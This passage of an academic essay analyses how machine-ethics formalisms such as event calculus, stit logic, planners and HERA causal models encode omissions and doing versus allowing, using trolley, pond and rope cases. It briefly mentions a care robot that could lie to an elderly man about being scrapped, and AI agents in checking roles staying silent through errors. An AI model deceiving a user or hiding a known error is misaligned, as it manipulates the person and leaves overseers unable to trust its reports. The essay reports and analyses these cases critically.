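An event is overtaken if another event possible at the same time has priority over it. The last two lines reverse the action's effects. Turning off a lamp makes "the light is on" false, so omitting to turn it off makes "the light is on" true. The light was already on, so the omission changes nothing in the world. Berreby and colleagues call such effects causal rather than operational. In their 2015 program, Anna's leaving a lamp on had no effects, but here it is one of the reasons the lamp is still on.

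The following encoding of the pond, which is not in their paper, uses these rules:

```
At time 1 the child is in the water and alive.

tire     automatic      needs: in water, not tired             effect: tired
weaken   automatic      needs: in water, tired, not exhausted  effect: exhausted
drown    automatic      needs: in water, exhausted, alive      effect: not alive
rescue   Anna's action  needs: in water, not exhausted         effect: not in water
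```

At time 1, Anna could rescue the child but doesn't, so her omission occurs. The child tires at time 1, weakens at time 2 and drowns at time 3.

Two rules link the omission to the death. An event causes a fluent if the fluent is among its effects and holds at the next time step. A fluent causes an automatic event if the fluent is a precondition of the event and the event occurs. Rescuing the child would make "in water" false, so omitting the rescue has "in water" as an effect. The child is still in the water at time 3, and being in the water is a precondition of drowning, so Anna's omission causes the drowning.

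This result depends on how the modeller divides up the actions. Suppose Clara is twenty metres away and must walk to the edge before she can pull the child out. If the walk is a separate action, omitting it has the effect "Clara is not at the edge". The drowning doesn't require that effect, so the causal chain stops there and Clara is not a cause. If the modeller had combined the walk and the rescue into one action, Clara would be a cause.

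As Berreby and colleagues point out, the reversed effects are harmless only if actions never make true what is already true. If a modeller forgets to specify that a rescue requires the child to be in the water, then omitting to rescue a child standing on the bank puts him in the pond. Another problem arises when two rescues are available at once. Suppose Anna throws a rope, which gets the child out, but doesn't swim. Under the printed rules, omitting to swim has the effect "in water", which holds at the next step regardless of the rope, so the child stays in the pond. Berreby and colleagues assume elsewhere that only one choice is possible at each time step, which avoids the clash but rules out most real scenes. It would be safer to use the reversed effects only for tracing causes and never for updating the world.

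### Causes, prevents, enables, excludes

Causing is one of four relations between events. The relation depends on whether the earlier event supplies or removes a precondition for the later one, and on whether the later event happens automatically or by someone's choice.

| | The later event is automatic | The later event is a choice |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event supplies a precondition | Causes: Anna's omission causes the drowning | Enables: unlocking the gate to the pond enables Anna's rescue, or her omission |
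| The earlier event removes a precondition | Prevents: Anna's rescue prevents the drowning | Excludes: locking the gate excludes both her rescue and her omission |

Berreby and colleagues treat choices separately because they think nobody can be fully causally responsible for another person's decision. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John only enables Pat's action, while Pat causes the harm. For a similar reason, only causing is transitive.

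In the pond case, this means that Anna causes the drowning if she stands at the water's edge and does nothing. If Dan locks the gate as she runs to help, he excludes her rescue, but no rule connects excluding the rescue to the drowning, so Dan is not one of its causes. This is odd, because most people would surely blame Dan more than Anna. A modeller could add a rule that excluding a rescue counts as causing the death. Berreby and colleagues show how to write a comparable rule for enabling, to capture John Gardner's view that complicity in a wrong is a cause of it.

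### Running the story again

A causal link doesn't show whether things could have gone differently, so Berreby and colleagues add four tests. They compare the actual story with alternatives that are identical up to the choice in question:

- Counterfactual validity: if the agent had chosen otherwise and all else had stayed equal, would the outcome have been absent?
- Cruciality: is the outcome absent from every alternative without that choice?
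- Extrinsic necessity: does the outcome occur in every alternative without that choice?
- Elicited necessity: does the outcome occur in every alternative with that choice?

The test of counterfactual validity uses a single alternative to the actual story, so the program needs a rule for what everyone does in that alternative. People repeat whatever they did in the actual story, if they still can. If the alternative makes new actions possible, nobody performs them, because "omissions are considered the default".

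In an example from the paper, Paul comes across a car wreck, gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Without the call, the driver would have recovered only partly, but rehabilitation could have completed the recovery. The alternative story without the call leaves out rehabilitation by default, so the call passes the counterfactual validity test. The call isn't crucial, though, because the driver also recovers fully in the alternative where rehabilitation goes ahead.

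The default also determines the result when Suzy breaks a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Billy's throw would be a new action, so in the alternative story he doesn't throw, the bottle survives and Suzy's throw passes the test. If an automatic launcher replaces Billy, it fires in the alternative story, the bottle still breaks and her throw fails the test. The program therefore treats a backup person as certain to stay idle, however reliable the person is.

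The other three tests cover every combination of choices, which makes extrinsic necessity hard to satisfy. Berreby and colleagues discuss a gangster who argues that another member of the mob would have killed the victim if he hadn't. By their definition the death was not necessary, because the other member could have refused.

### The step after an omission

An agent who has just omitted an action can't perform it at the next step, even if its preconditions still hold. Berreby and colleagues added this ban to stop the same omission from occurring repeatedly. The program needs a rule like this because an omission inherits its action's priority. A modeller who wants to allow last-moment rescues might drop the exhaustion limit and give rescuing priority over drowning. Omitting to rescue would then also have priority over drowning, and would delay it by a step. If Anna could omit the rescue at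 every step, the child would stay afloat for as long as she ignored him. With the ban, the drowning occurs one step later.

The ban also rules out rescues that Anna could have made. In the original encoding, the child isn't exhausted until time 3, so Anna should still be able to reach him at time 2. But the program rejects any story in which she hesitates at time 1 and jumps in at time 2. The table shows how this affects the tests, including a version in which Bob arrives at time 2 and could pull the child out but doesn't.

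| Omission | Counterfactually valid and crucial? | Makes the death unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna at time 1, alone | Yes | Yes |
| Anna at time 1, alone, with the ban removed | Yes | No |
| Anna at time 1, with Bob arriving at time 2 | Yes | No |
| Bob at time 2 | Yes | Yes |

Berreby and colleagues hold that an agent who makes an avoidable outcome unavoidable bears more responsibility for it. When Anna is alone, she is judged more responsible in this way for hesitating for a single step, and only because of the ban. How unfair that is depends on how long a step lasts, since losing one second might not matter but losing a minute could be fatal.

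### Too many omitters

Like the ten people in the dark room, ten strong swimmers around the pond all count as causes, since the rules produce an omission for each of them. If each swimmer could also have thrown a rope or a lifebelt, there are thirty omissions. For a vehicle that chooses new commands many times a second, the count would soon reach the thousands. Such a list of causes doesn't help much in deciding who is responsible, because it includes everyone who could have helped.

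Berreby and colleagues suggest that people may share the blame if many of them could have helped, and they offer cruciality as a test for this. They contrast a drug user whose doctor alone could have noticed the problem with one whose relatives could all have noticed it. The test works when somebody helps. If one of ten swimmers saves a child whom any of them could have saved, that rescue was not crucial. But when nobody helps, all ten omissions are crucial, because reversing any one of them saves the child. The test therefore gives the same result for a lone bystander as for one of ten. Elicited necessity can distinguish between people whose chances to help come one after another, but it puts the extra weight on whoever came last, as it did with Bob.

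A common reply is to count an omission only if the agent had a duty to act. Du and Chen (2026) take this approach in *Audita*, a system that assigns responsibility when groups of robots and AI agents cause harm. Its causal model has a variable for every command an agent sent, but includes a missing command only if some agent was required to send it. They tested the system on 74 simulated accidents in which a machine struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent the required halt command. In every case, Audita blamed only the agent that should have sent it. Removing one command at a time and checking whether the accident still happened always put the blame on the innocent agent that had acted. Language models used as judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the agent with the duty.

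This shortens the list of causes, but what stays on it then depends mostly on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. At the pond, a legal code that doesn't require strangers to attempt rescues would take all ten swimmers off the list, while Foot's duty to aid would presumably keep them all on it. Only a special duty, such as a lifeguard's, picks out one person. There can also be many duty-holders. Du and Chen examined an existing collection of failures by teams of AI agents. In 58.7% of them, an agent with a checking or coordinating role had stayed silent through the decisive error and was not blamed.

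Counting only failures to do what people expected is less promising. If "expected" means "usual", a bystander who walks past would cause a death only in a town where people usually help. If it means what others are entitled to demand, the restriction is another version of the one about duties.

A modeler can easily add a knowledge condition by making "the agent knows about the child" a precondition of the rescue. This rightly clears a swimmer who couldn't have noticed the child. But it also clears a lifeguard who was looking at her phone, and it clears none of the ten swimmers if all of them are watching. Anyone could also avoid omitting a rescue by looking away before noticing the child. Du and Chen build a related condition into the duties they define, which can depend only on what an agent sent or failed to send and on the messages it acted on. They prove that if agents who follow the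 rules can still make honest mistakes, no such standard can both clear everyone who complied and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

Duties and knowledge matter for responsibility, but they don't have to be part of the definition of a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues base their account of causation on that of the legal scholar Richard Wright, who divides an injury case into three stages. A court first identifies conduct that might make the defendant liable, then asks whether that conduct contributed to the injury, and finally considers whether other causes reduce or remove the liability. Only the second stage is purely factual. A program could follow the same order, using duties and knowledge to select whose omissions to examine and then applying the same causal rules to everyone.

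### An omission as a plain negation

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, does not use omission events. Olson's logic, FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic), tests whether a way of acting would still achieve the agent's purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. Olson writes "Anna rescues the child" as Does(anna, rescue) and the omission as ¬Does(anna, rescue). The omission does not require that Anna be able to act, so she also omits the rescue if she is asleep or in another country. Under Berreby and colleagues' rules, she would not omit the rescue in those situations, provided the modeller had made being awake and nearby preconditions of the rescue.

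FULL lets a modeller state that an omission causes something, for example Causes(¬Does(anna, rescue), Drowned(child)). Olson argues that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally, and that accepting this means accepting that omissions can be causes. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because Anna could be wrong to neglect a duty to help even if her omission caused nothing.

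FULL doesn't give a full account of causation, but it has a rule that if X causes Y, then X implies Y. This rule can lead to a contradiction when there is more than one bystander. Suppose the modeller writes the same causal law for Bob as for Anna, and Bob pulls the child out while Anna stands still. Anna's omission still implies that the child drowned, even though the child didn't. To avoid this, the modeller has to weaken each law so that Anna's omission causes the child to drown only if nobody else helps.

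FULL reduces the number of omissions that need judging, because it evaluates only maxims, which pair something an agent does or omits with a purpose. If Anna stays on the bank to keep her clothes dry, FULL can evaluate the maxim of not rescuing the child in order to keep her clothes dry. It doesn't judge a person who never noticed the child, because that person has no such maxim, but for the same reason it also doesn't judge someone who watched the child drown for no purpose.

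### Refraining in stit logic

Stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", describes choices rather than events. Each choice rules out some possible futures. In the deliberative version, an agent sees to it that *p* only if her choice guarantees *p* and, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9* explains, *p* could also have turned out false. Refraining is again B¬B*p*, with B now read as "sees to it that".

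Let *p* be "the child is out of the water", and suppose that a rescue by Anna would certainly succeed. If she stays on the bank, she refrains from saving the child, because her choice doesn't guarantee *p* and another choice would have. If she can't swim and has no other way to help, she doesn't refrain, because none of her choices guarantees *p*. For the same reason, if a rescue would only probably succeed, she can refrain from trying to save the child but not from saving him. Her knowledge makes no difference in stit logic, so she can refrain from saving a child she hasn't noticed, which makes this notion weaker than refraining in Clarke's sense.

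If ten reliable swimmers stay on the bank, each one refrains from saving the child, but none of them individually sees to it that he drowns, because each one's choice leaves open that another will help. Only the ten together see to it that he drowns. This seems a better description than saying that each swimmer separately causes the death. However, if Anna is alone, staying on the bank guarantees the death, so she sees to it that the child drowns, just as she would by holding him under. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, argue more generally that stit logic concentrates on the states that agents reach rather than on the actions that lead there, which makes it harder to model the difference between acting and not acting.

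Logicians of agency have also asked whether refraining from refraining from an action is equivalent to doing it. As *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994) discusses, the equivalence holds if no agent makes infinitely many choices in a finite time. Berreby and colleagues don't need to prove a similar equivalence, because they define the reversal of an omission as the corresponding action.

### Absences and the NESS test

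Sarmiento and colleagues trace causes with Wright's NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In their example, two factories discharge waste into a lake at the same time, each releasing enough to leave a village without drinking water. Neither discharge is a but-for cause, since the other would have been enough, but both are causes under the NESS test because each is necessary to a sufficient set that doesn't include the other.

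In their action language, conditions can be negative, so an absence can belong to a sufficient set, but only events that occurred can be causes. Suppose the drowning needs the condition "there is no lifebelt at the pond". If a vandal threw the lifebelt away during the story, that act is a cause because it made the condition true. If there never was a lifebelt, the program traces the condition to a placeholder event before the story begins, and the council that never provided one doesn't appear anywhere.

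Anna's failure to rescue the child doesn't count as a cause either. He was in the water because he fell in, so the fall counts as a cause instead. Adding Berreby and colleagues' omission events wouldn't change this, because Sarmiento and colleagues count an event as making a fluent true only if the fluent was false beforehand. This rule makes sense for actions, since pressing the "on" button of a lamp that is already lit doesn't light it. But an omission can never meet the condition, because its effects are already true when it occurs. Berreby and colleagues' rules lack the condition, which is why Anna's omission counts as a cause in their program.

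Sarmiento and colleagues recognise the gap and plan to add a relation of preventing, because it matters ethically whether an agent could have averted a harm and didn't.

Other versions of the NESS test allow absences more readily. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states the test for events that actually occurred, and objects that it doesn't define what makes a set of events sufficient. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) sketches a version based on variables and their values, in which "Anna rescues the child = 0" can be an element of a sufficient set like any other. At the pond, a sufficient set for the drowning would contain the child's being in the water and a zero for each of the ten swimmers. Removing any one zero would make the set insufficient, so all ten swimmers would again be causes.

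## Writing inaction as an empty step in a planner

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Berreby and colleagues gave every action its own omission, but a planner can represent inaction with a single null action. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) calls it the empty action. It has no preconditions, so the agent can always take it, and it has no effects. HERA judges one action at a time, but this paper aims to judge whole plans, because a step that looks bad in isolation may be needed for something good later.

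If the agent changes nothing, the harm in this model comes from automatic events. The modeller lists the times at which each event will occur if its conditions hold. At each step the agent's action takes effect first, followed by any events due at that time. If the agent's plan ends before the last event, the planner fills the remaining steps with empty actions, so a plan can't look harmless merely because it stops early.

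### From the lever to the death

The switch case needs one action and one automatic event:

```
pull      agent's action            moves the lever to its other position

advance   automatic, times 1 and 2
            tram at start, lever right  ->  tram on right track
            tram at start, lever left   ->  tram on left track
            tram on right track         ->  the five are dead
            tram on left track          ->  the one is dead
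```

The lever starts on the right. Lindner and colleagues assign +5 to the survival of the group of five and −5 to their death, and +1 to the survival of the one man and −1 to his death. A plan's value is the total for its final state.

| Time | Empty plan | Pulling the lever at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tram enters the right track | The tram enters the left track |
| 2 | The five die | The one man dies |
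| Final value | 1 − 5 = −4 | 5 − 1 = +4 |

Neither death is an effect of anything the agent does. Pulling affects only the lever, and the event causes whichever death follows, so this model does not build deaths into the options. The footbridge model is built less carefully, since it makes the man's death on the track a direct effect of the push.

### Why the empty plan never does harm

The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if every bad fact in its final state would still hold no matter which of its steps we replaced with empty actions. This rules out pulling the lever, because the one man would live if we replaced the pull with an empty action. The empty plan is permissible despite the deaths that follow, because replacing its steps with empty actions changes nothing.

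This argument doesn't depend on any detail of the trolley case, so the empty plan passes in every model, however many people die and however easily the agent could have saved them. It passes because the empty plan is also the baseline, so inaction is compared with itself. Lindner and colleagues wrote in a 2018 workshop version of the paper that they regard remaining inactive as neutral, but the result doesn't depend on that rating. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) states the principle more briefly, as a requirement that the plan must not cause any bad fact in the final state.

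The definition covers every selection of steps because harms can have more than one sufficient cause. If a nurse gives a patient two doses of a drug and either would be lethal, skipping only one would not save the patient but skipping both would, so the plan fails. A plan with *n* steps therefore has up to 2ⁿ versions to check. Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

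Replacing a step can also make a later step impossible, for example if the agent has to unlock the lever before pulling it. Lindner and colleagues skip the impossible step, but their formula leaves the state unchanged, which, taken literally, also stops the trolley for that step. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) replaces the impossible step with an empty action, so the automatic events still occur.

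Benninger built a planner that looks for plans satisfying the do-no-harm principle. The search penalises a partial plan for each bad fact that removing one or more of its steps would avoid, so a plan with no steps is never penalised. A faster variant counts every bad fact, whether or not the plan caused it, so it distinguishes doing harm from allowing it only when it checks the finished plan.

Like the but-for test, the principle can fail when there is a backup cause, so it can permit an obvious killing. In an example from Frances Howard-Snyder that *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* discusses, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. If the modeller writes the second shot as an automatic event, the principle permits Sassan's plan.

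### Forbidding avoidable harm

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Lindner and colleagues turn this into an Asimovian principle, which permits a plan only if no alternative plan would have prevented any of the bad facts in its final state. If the side track is clear, this principle correctly forbids leaving the lever alone and permits pulling it, a verdict that the do-no-harm principle can't produce.

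With a man on the side track, neither option is permissible. Pulling the lever ends with his death, which doing nothing would have prevented, and doing nothing ends with five deaths, which pulling the lever would have prevented. Neither option is permissible in the footbridge case either. The principle applies to each harm separately, without comparing their severity or number, so no plan would be permissible even if pulling the lever saved five lives and only bruised someone's arm, as long as the model listed the bruise as a bad fact.

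These verdicts depend on a loose reading of the word "plan". Lindner and colleagues define a plan as a sequence that reaches the goal, which in both trolley cases is that the five survive. Doing nothing doesn't reach that goal, so under the strict definition it is not an alternative plan, the death on the side track is unavoidable, and pulling the lever is permissible. Since they report that no plan is permissible, they must be counting sequences that miss the goal as plans.

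Judging inaction this way takes more computation because the Asimovian principle requires a search through everything else the agent could have done, while the do-no-harm principle requires examining only cut-down versions of the given plan. Lindner and colleagues prove that applying the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe makes it harder than applying the do-no-harm principle.

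### Double effect for a plan with no actions

Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect has five conditions. They don't apply these conditions to doing nothing, but the verdicts follow from the definitions if the idle sequence again counts as a plan.

| Condition | Empty plan in either trolley case |
|---|---|
| No action in the plan is bad in itself | Passes, if the empty action is neutral |
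| The goal includes something good | Passes (the five survive) |
| The goal includes nothing bad | Passes |
| No bad fact is a means to the goal | Passes |
| The final state has a positive total value | Fails (−4) |

So double effect rules out standing by, although the do-no-harm principle can't. In the switch case, pulling the lever is the only permissible plan. In the footbridge case, pushing is impermissible because Lindner and colleagues rate it as bad in itself and because the death is a means, while standing by is impermissible because of its total utility. The agent therefore has no permissible option, as in the model of Bonnemains and colleagues.

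The failure on the last condition depends on what else is in the model, because the total includes every valued fact, not just those the choice affects. Suppose the modeller adds ten people who are safe at home, each worth +1 while alive. The total for standing by rises from −4 to +6, and letting the five die becomes permissible. In Kamm's case of five people on each track, both options total 0, so both fail, even though leaving the lever alone should clearly be allowed.

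The first condition does not help show that a particular omission is impermissible. A modeller could give the empty action a negative value, but doing nothing would then be impermissible even when nobody is in danger, and so would pulling the lever once the planner had filled out the plan with empty steps.

More seriously, the condition on means cannot classify any harm as a means in an empty plan. A bad fact counts as a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from reaching its goal. In the footbridge case, if the death is deleted from the effects of the push, the man stays on the bridge and the five die, so his death is a means. The empty action has no effects to delete, so no harm can meet this condition.

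In a model of Foot's beggar, one automatic event makes him starve, another allows the research to go ahead once he is dead, and the research has more value than his life. An agent who wants the research done refuses him food by taking the empty action, and this plan passes all five conditions. If the agent poisoned him instead, the plan would fail, because deleting the death from the poisoning would stop the research. A preliminary definition in the 2018 version also covered effects of automatic events. Under that definition, the starvation would count as a means, so the refusal would also be impermissible under double effect.

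### Holding a rope

In the trolley cases it is obvious which option is the empty plan. It is less obvious when the agent is already doing something that keeps a person alive. Suppose somebody is hanging from a rope, an agent is holding the other end, and rescuers will arrive after time 2. Here are two ways to write this in the same planning language:

```
Grip must be renewed                 start: grip slack, person alive
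  hold      agent's action           grip becomes firm
  tug       automatic, times 1, 2    grip firm   ->  grip becomes slack
                                     grip slack  ->  person dead

Grip persists                        start: grip firm, person alive
  release   agent's action           grip becomes slack
  tug       automatic, times 1, 2    grip slack  ->  person dead
```

In the first model, the agent saves the person by holding twice. If she takes the empty action at time 0, the grip is still slack when the tug comes, and the person falls. In the second model, the grip stays firm by inertia, so the person survives unless the agent releases it. Both models represent a hand that either stays closed or opens, and in both the person dies if it opens.

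| | Grip must be renewed | Grip persists |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent lets go | The empty plan | Release |
| Do-no-harm principle | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Asimovian principle | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the do-no-harm principle, the verdict depends entirely on whether the grip is inertial, persisting unless an action changes it. If it is, letting go is an action and holding on is inaction; otherwise the labels are reversed. Choosing which properties persist may seem to the modeller like a technical decision, but it also determines which conduct counts as doing harm.

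The Asimovian principle is unaffected because it compares only the final states that the agent can reach, and these are the same in both models. The goal and the total value are also the same, and the death is an effect of the tug in both, so the double effect verdict can differ only if the modeller rates releasing as bad in itself. The second model has a release action that can be given this rating, whereas in the first, letting go is the same empty action that the agent takes everywhere else.

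One way to choose between the models is to imagine that the agent faints. A hand would open, so its grip needs renewing, whereas a self-locking clamp would stay shut. Under a similar test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alan Donagan, an agent allows an outcome if it would have occurred even had she not exercised her agency at the time, and otherwise does it. Replacing steps with the empty action is a formal version of this test, so adopting the do-no-harm principle also means adopting Donagan's disputed account of doing and allowing.

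The entry also describes cases that count against this account. A driver whose brakes have failed must hold on to a tree to keep his light vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. If he lets go, he kills the pedestrian, even though the vehicle would also have rolled if he had fainted. In a case from Bennett, an agent finds herself sitting on somebody's chest, and the person will suffocate unless she moves. Staying still is the empty plan, but it looks like doing harm.

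Newer tools may make the choice harder to notice. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), users upload files describing the planning problem, and a language model helps turn ethical principles into rules for the planner. The uploaded files would normally determine whether a grip persists, before anyone reviews the ethical rules.

### Withdrawing aid

Philosophers treat the rope case as one of withdrawing aid, and McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) partly defends modelling it in two ways. He asks whether the aid is self-sustaining or needs more from the agent, which resembles asking whether a grip persists. On his account, an agent who took hold of the rope to help and then stops holding it merely allows the death, but if she had tied it to a tree and now unties it, she does harm.

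The match is imperfect, however. McMahan's test also depends on who provided the aid, so a stranger who pries the agent's fingers open does harm, however much effort the grip required. Aid that needs no further action can also fail to be self-sustaining. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) quotes him as saying that this can happen because the aid uses resources that properly belong to the provider. Suppose the agent's own winch holds the rope and runs on her fuel. In a planner, the winch keeps holding by inertia, so switching it off is an action and the do-no-harm principle forbids it. On McMahan's account, she may merely be allowing the person to die by switching it off.

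The planner also departs from him on abandoned rescues. Suppose the grip persists but starts slack, and the agent grabs the rope at time 0 and releases it at time 1. The person dies, as he would have if she had never touched the rope. The empty plan is permissible, but grabbing and releasing is not, because replacing only the release with an empty step would save him. Lindner and colleagues intended this kind of result, because they don't want a plan to remove a harm and then bring it back. They contrast their principle with one from Weld and Etzioni (1994) that accepts a harm in the final state if it was already there at the start. That exception wouldn't cover the abandoned rescue, since the person is alive at the start.

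McMahan's example is a rescuer who pushes away a drowning man because the man has panicked and is about to drown them both. McMahan finds it absurd that starting a rescue could make someone a killer. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* agrees that the rescuer may push the man away, but classifies the push as causing death, because the rescuer makes a change without which the man would not have died when he did. On this view, some ways of causing death are permissible, and it would be absurd to forbid withdrawing aid that one was free never to give. A do-no-harm planner classifies the withdrawal the same way but forbids it.

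The same paper objects that McMahan's test already relies partly on moral judgments. Resources that "properly belong" to someone are resources she may rightfully use, so McMahan risks calling a withdrawal "letting die" because it is permissible. The paper illustrates its alternative with a person sheltering from a blizzard. If he stops feeding the fire, he lets himself die, but if he walks out into the cold, he causes his own death. This distinction is easy to encode in a planner, since the fire needs new wood while the walls stay up by themselves.

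*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* accepts that ownership matters, and changes McMahan's burning-building case so that a private citizen moves the safety net to save his wife. He merely allows the person falling towards the net to die if the net is his own, but does harm if it belongs to that person. His motive and movements are the same in both versions. To tell them apart, a planner would need a variable for who owns the net and a principle that uses it, because the versions don't differ in the empty action or in what persists.

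## Representing refraining in structural causal models

A planner's empty action has no effects because the modeller gives it none. In a structural causal model, refraining can have its own variable, and the equations then determine what it causes. HERA, a software library that tests actions against several moral principles, takes this approach. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presented the library together with IMMANUEL, a robot that explains HERA's verdicts aloud.

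HERA's version of double effect builds on Bentzen's *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), which determines whether an action is permissible by checking whether a certain formula is true. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, Bentzen (2016) describes how the models combine stit logic, which represents the agents' choices, with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which represent the consequences. The actions are at the root of the graph, so once every agent has chosen, the equations determine everything else.

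### The parts of a causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues call their models causal agency models. Each one contains:

- action variables, exactly one of which is true in each option;
- consequence variables, each with an equation that makes it true or false;
- a list of what the agent intends by each action, limited to the action itself and things that the action influences;
- a utility for each action and consequence, given as a whole number.

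In the switch case, a1 stands for throwing the switch and a2 for refraining. The variable c1 is true if the one man dies, and c2 is true if the five die. The equations are c1 := a1 and c2 := not a1. The utilities match those in the planning model, with +5 or −5 for the five and +1 or −1 for the one man. An agent who throws the switch intends that the five survive.

HERA uses the but-for test for causation, but the 2017 paper misstates how interventions work. Under its definition, every variable except the one changed keeps its old value, so no action could cause anything except itself. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) instead recalculate the other variables from their equations, which is evidently what they meant in 2017. Action variables have no equations, so the other actions stay as they were.

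### Why refraining causes nothing

When the agent refrains, a1 is false and a2 is true. If a2 is then set to false, the five still die, because a2 appears in no equation and a1 is still false. Refraining is therefore not a but-for cause of their deaths. Bentzen (2017), in *Formal Ethics for Social Robots*, gives the same argument for a case where pushing a small car would stop a hacked self-driving vehicle, killing one person and saving four. Setting "refrain" to false leaves "push" false, so refraining doesn't cause the four deaths.

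This result is deliberate. Lindner and colleagues write in a footnote that "refraining from action never directly causes harm, while it might let harm happen". In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney turn this into a rule that the refrain variable never appears in an equation.

Yet the published switch model does link the agent's inaction to the five deaths, because the definition of a cause also covers negations. When the agent refrains, "not a1" is true, and making it false would save the five. So in the model, not throwing the switch ("not a1") causes the deaths but refraining from throwing it (a2) does not, even though they are the same thing in this story. The double-effect conditions depend only on what the chosen action variable causes, here a2, so the link doesn't change the verdict. Lindner and colleagues use a separate variable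 for refraining because, with more than two options, "not a1" could also be true when the agent does some third thing. That is a good reason to have the variable, but it doesn't explain why the variable should have no effects.

### Not applicable, permissible or forbidden

Lindner and colleagues' table of results marks double effect as "N/A" for refraining, because they think it makes no sense to apply the principle to an option with no direct consequences. But their text says that double effect permits both throwing the switch and refraining. Their definition, read literally, gives a third answer. The table in this section applies the definition's five conditions and gives both actions a utility of 0, as Lindner and Möllney do in a similar case.

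| Condition | Throwing the switch | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| The action's own utility is not negative | Passes | Passes |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Passes | Passes |
| The agent intends some good consequence | Passes (the five survive) | Fails |
| No bad consequence causes a good one | Passes | Passes |
| The consequences of the action have a total utility above 0 | Passes (5 − 1 = 4) | Fails (0) |

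Refraining fails the third condition because an agent can intend only what the action influences, and refraining influences nothing. It fails the last because nothing adds up to zero. (Throwing the switch passes only if the survival of the five, "not c2", counts as a consequence. The definition of a direct consequence mentions only variables, not their negations, and without the survivals the total would be −1.)

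The literal reading has an absurd result in another of their examples. A care robot could get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it can't motivate him. The lie works by giving him a false belief, which is a bad means, so double effect forbids it. But refraining from lying fails the same two conditions as refraining from throwing the switch, so a robot that followed the definition literally would be forbidden both to lie and to refrain from lying.

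Lindner and colleagues avoid this by saying that refraining from lying is permissible because it brings nothing about. A programmer could add that as a rule, but the rule would also permit leaving the switch alone when the side track is empty.

HERA's other principles in the 2017 paper don't have this problem, because they compare whole outcomes regardless of what caused them. The utilitarian principle gives throwing the switch a total of +4 and refraining −4, so it forbids refraining.

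### Three ways to write the switch

A modeller who thinks that refraining should have effects can change the equations. Here are the published version and two alternatives:

```
Published            c1 := a1      c2 := not a1
Refraining kills     c1 := a1      c2 := a2
One variable         c1 := a       c2 := not a
```

All three models predict the same deaths. If the agent throws the switch, one man dies, and if not, five do. The models differ in the result of the but-for test.

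| Encoding | What throwing causes | What refraining causes | Throwing | Refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | One death, five survivals (+4) | Nothing (0) | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Refraining kills | One death (−1) | Five deaths (−5) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One variable | One death, five survivals (+4) | Five deaths, one survival (−4) | Permitted | Forbidden |

With c2 := a2, refraining becomes a but-for cause of the five deaths, since setting a2 to false saves them. But throwing the switch no longer saves anybody. If the agent throws it and the modeller then sets a1 to false, a2 stays false, so the five survive without the throw. The agent therefore can't intend to save them by throwing the switch, because the action has no influence on whether they die.

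The encoding with one variable treats refraining as "not a", where a is throwing the switch. Setting a to true kills the one man and saves the five, so refraining causes the five deaths and also the one man's survival. The agent can intend that survival, so refraining fails only because of the total utility. This encoding departs from HERA's requirement that exactly one action variable be true, which would force an agent with only one variable to throw the switch. The trolley model in Lindner and Bentzen has a single variable, "pull", so strictly speaking it covers only pulling. To judge refraining, the modeller has to count the negation as an option and specify what the agent intends by it.

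The table shows refraining as forbidden under all three encodings, but the choice of encoding affects the verdicts of other principles. Lindner and Möllney discuss a trolley case with one person on each track. HERA's do-no-harm principle, which permits an action if it causes nothing bad, forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining. Under either alternative encoding, it would forbid both. One reason HERA can generate for permitting refraining is that the death of the person ahead is not caused. This would be true in any model that followed Lindner and Möllney's rule, no matter how many people died or how easily the agent could have saved them, but a listener would probably take it as a finding about the trolley case.

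Lindner and Bentzen's model of a drowning is just as sensitive to the encoding. They formalise Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Alice is drowning, and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The equation is drown := accident and not rescue, so refraining causes nothing. It therefore treats nobody as a means, and the principle permits it. Lindner and Bentzen rule it out by adding a second principle, which requires the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. If the equation were drown := accident and refrain, this addition would be unnecessary under the broader of their two readings, which counts anyone affected by an action's direct consequences as treated as a means. Refraining would then affect Alice without having a goal that benefits her, so Kant's principle would forbid it.

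### Why no equation can do both

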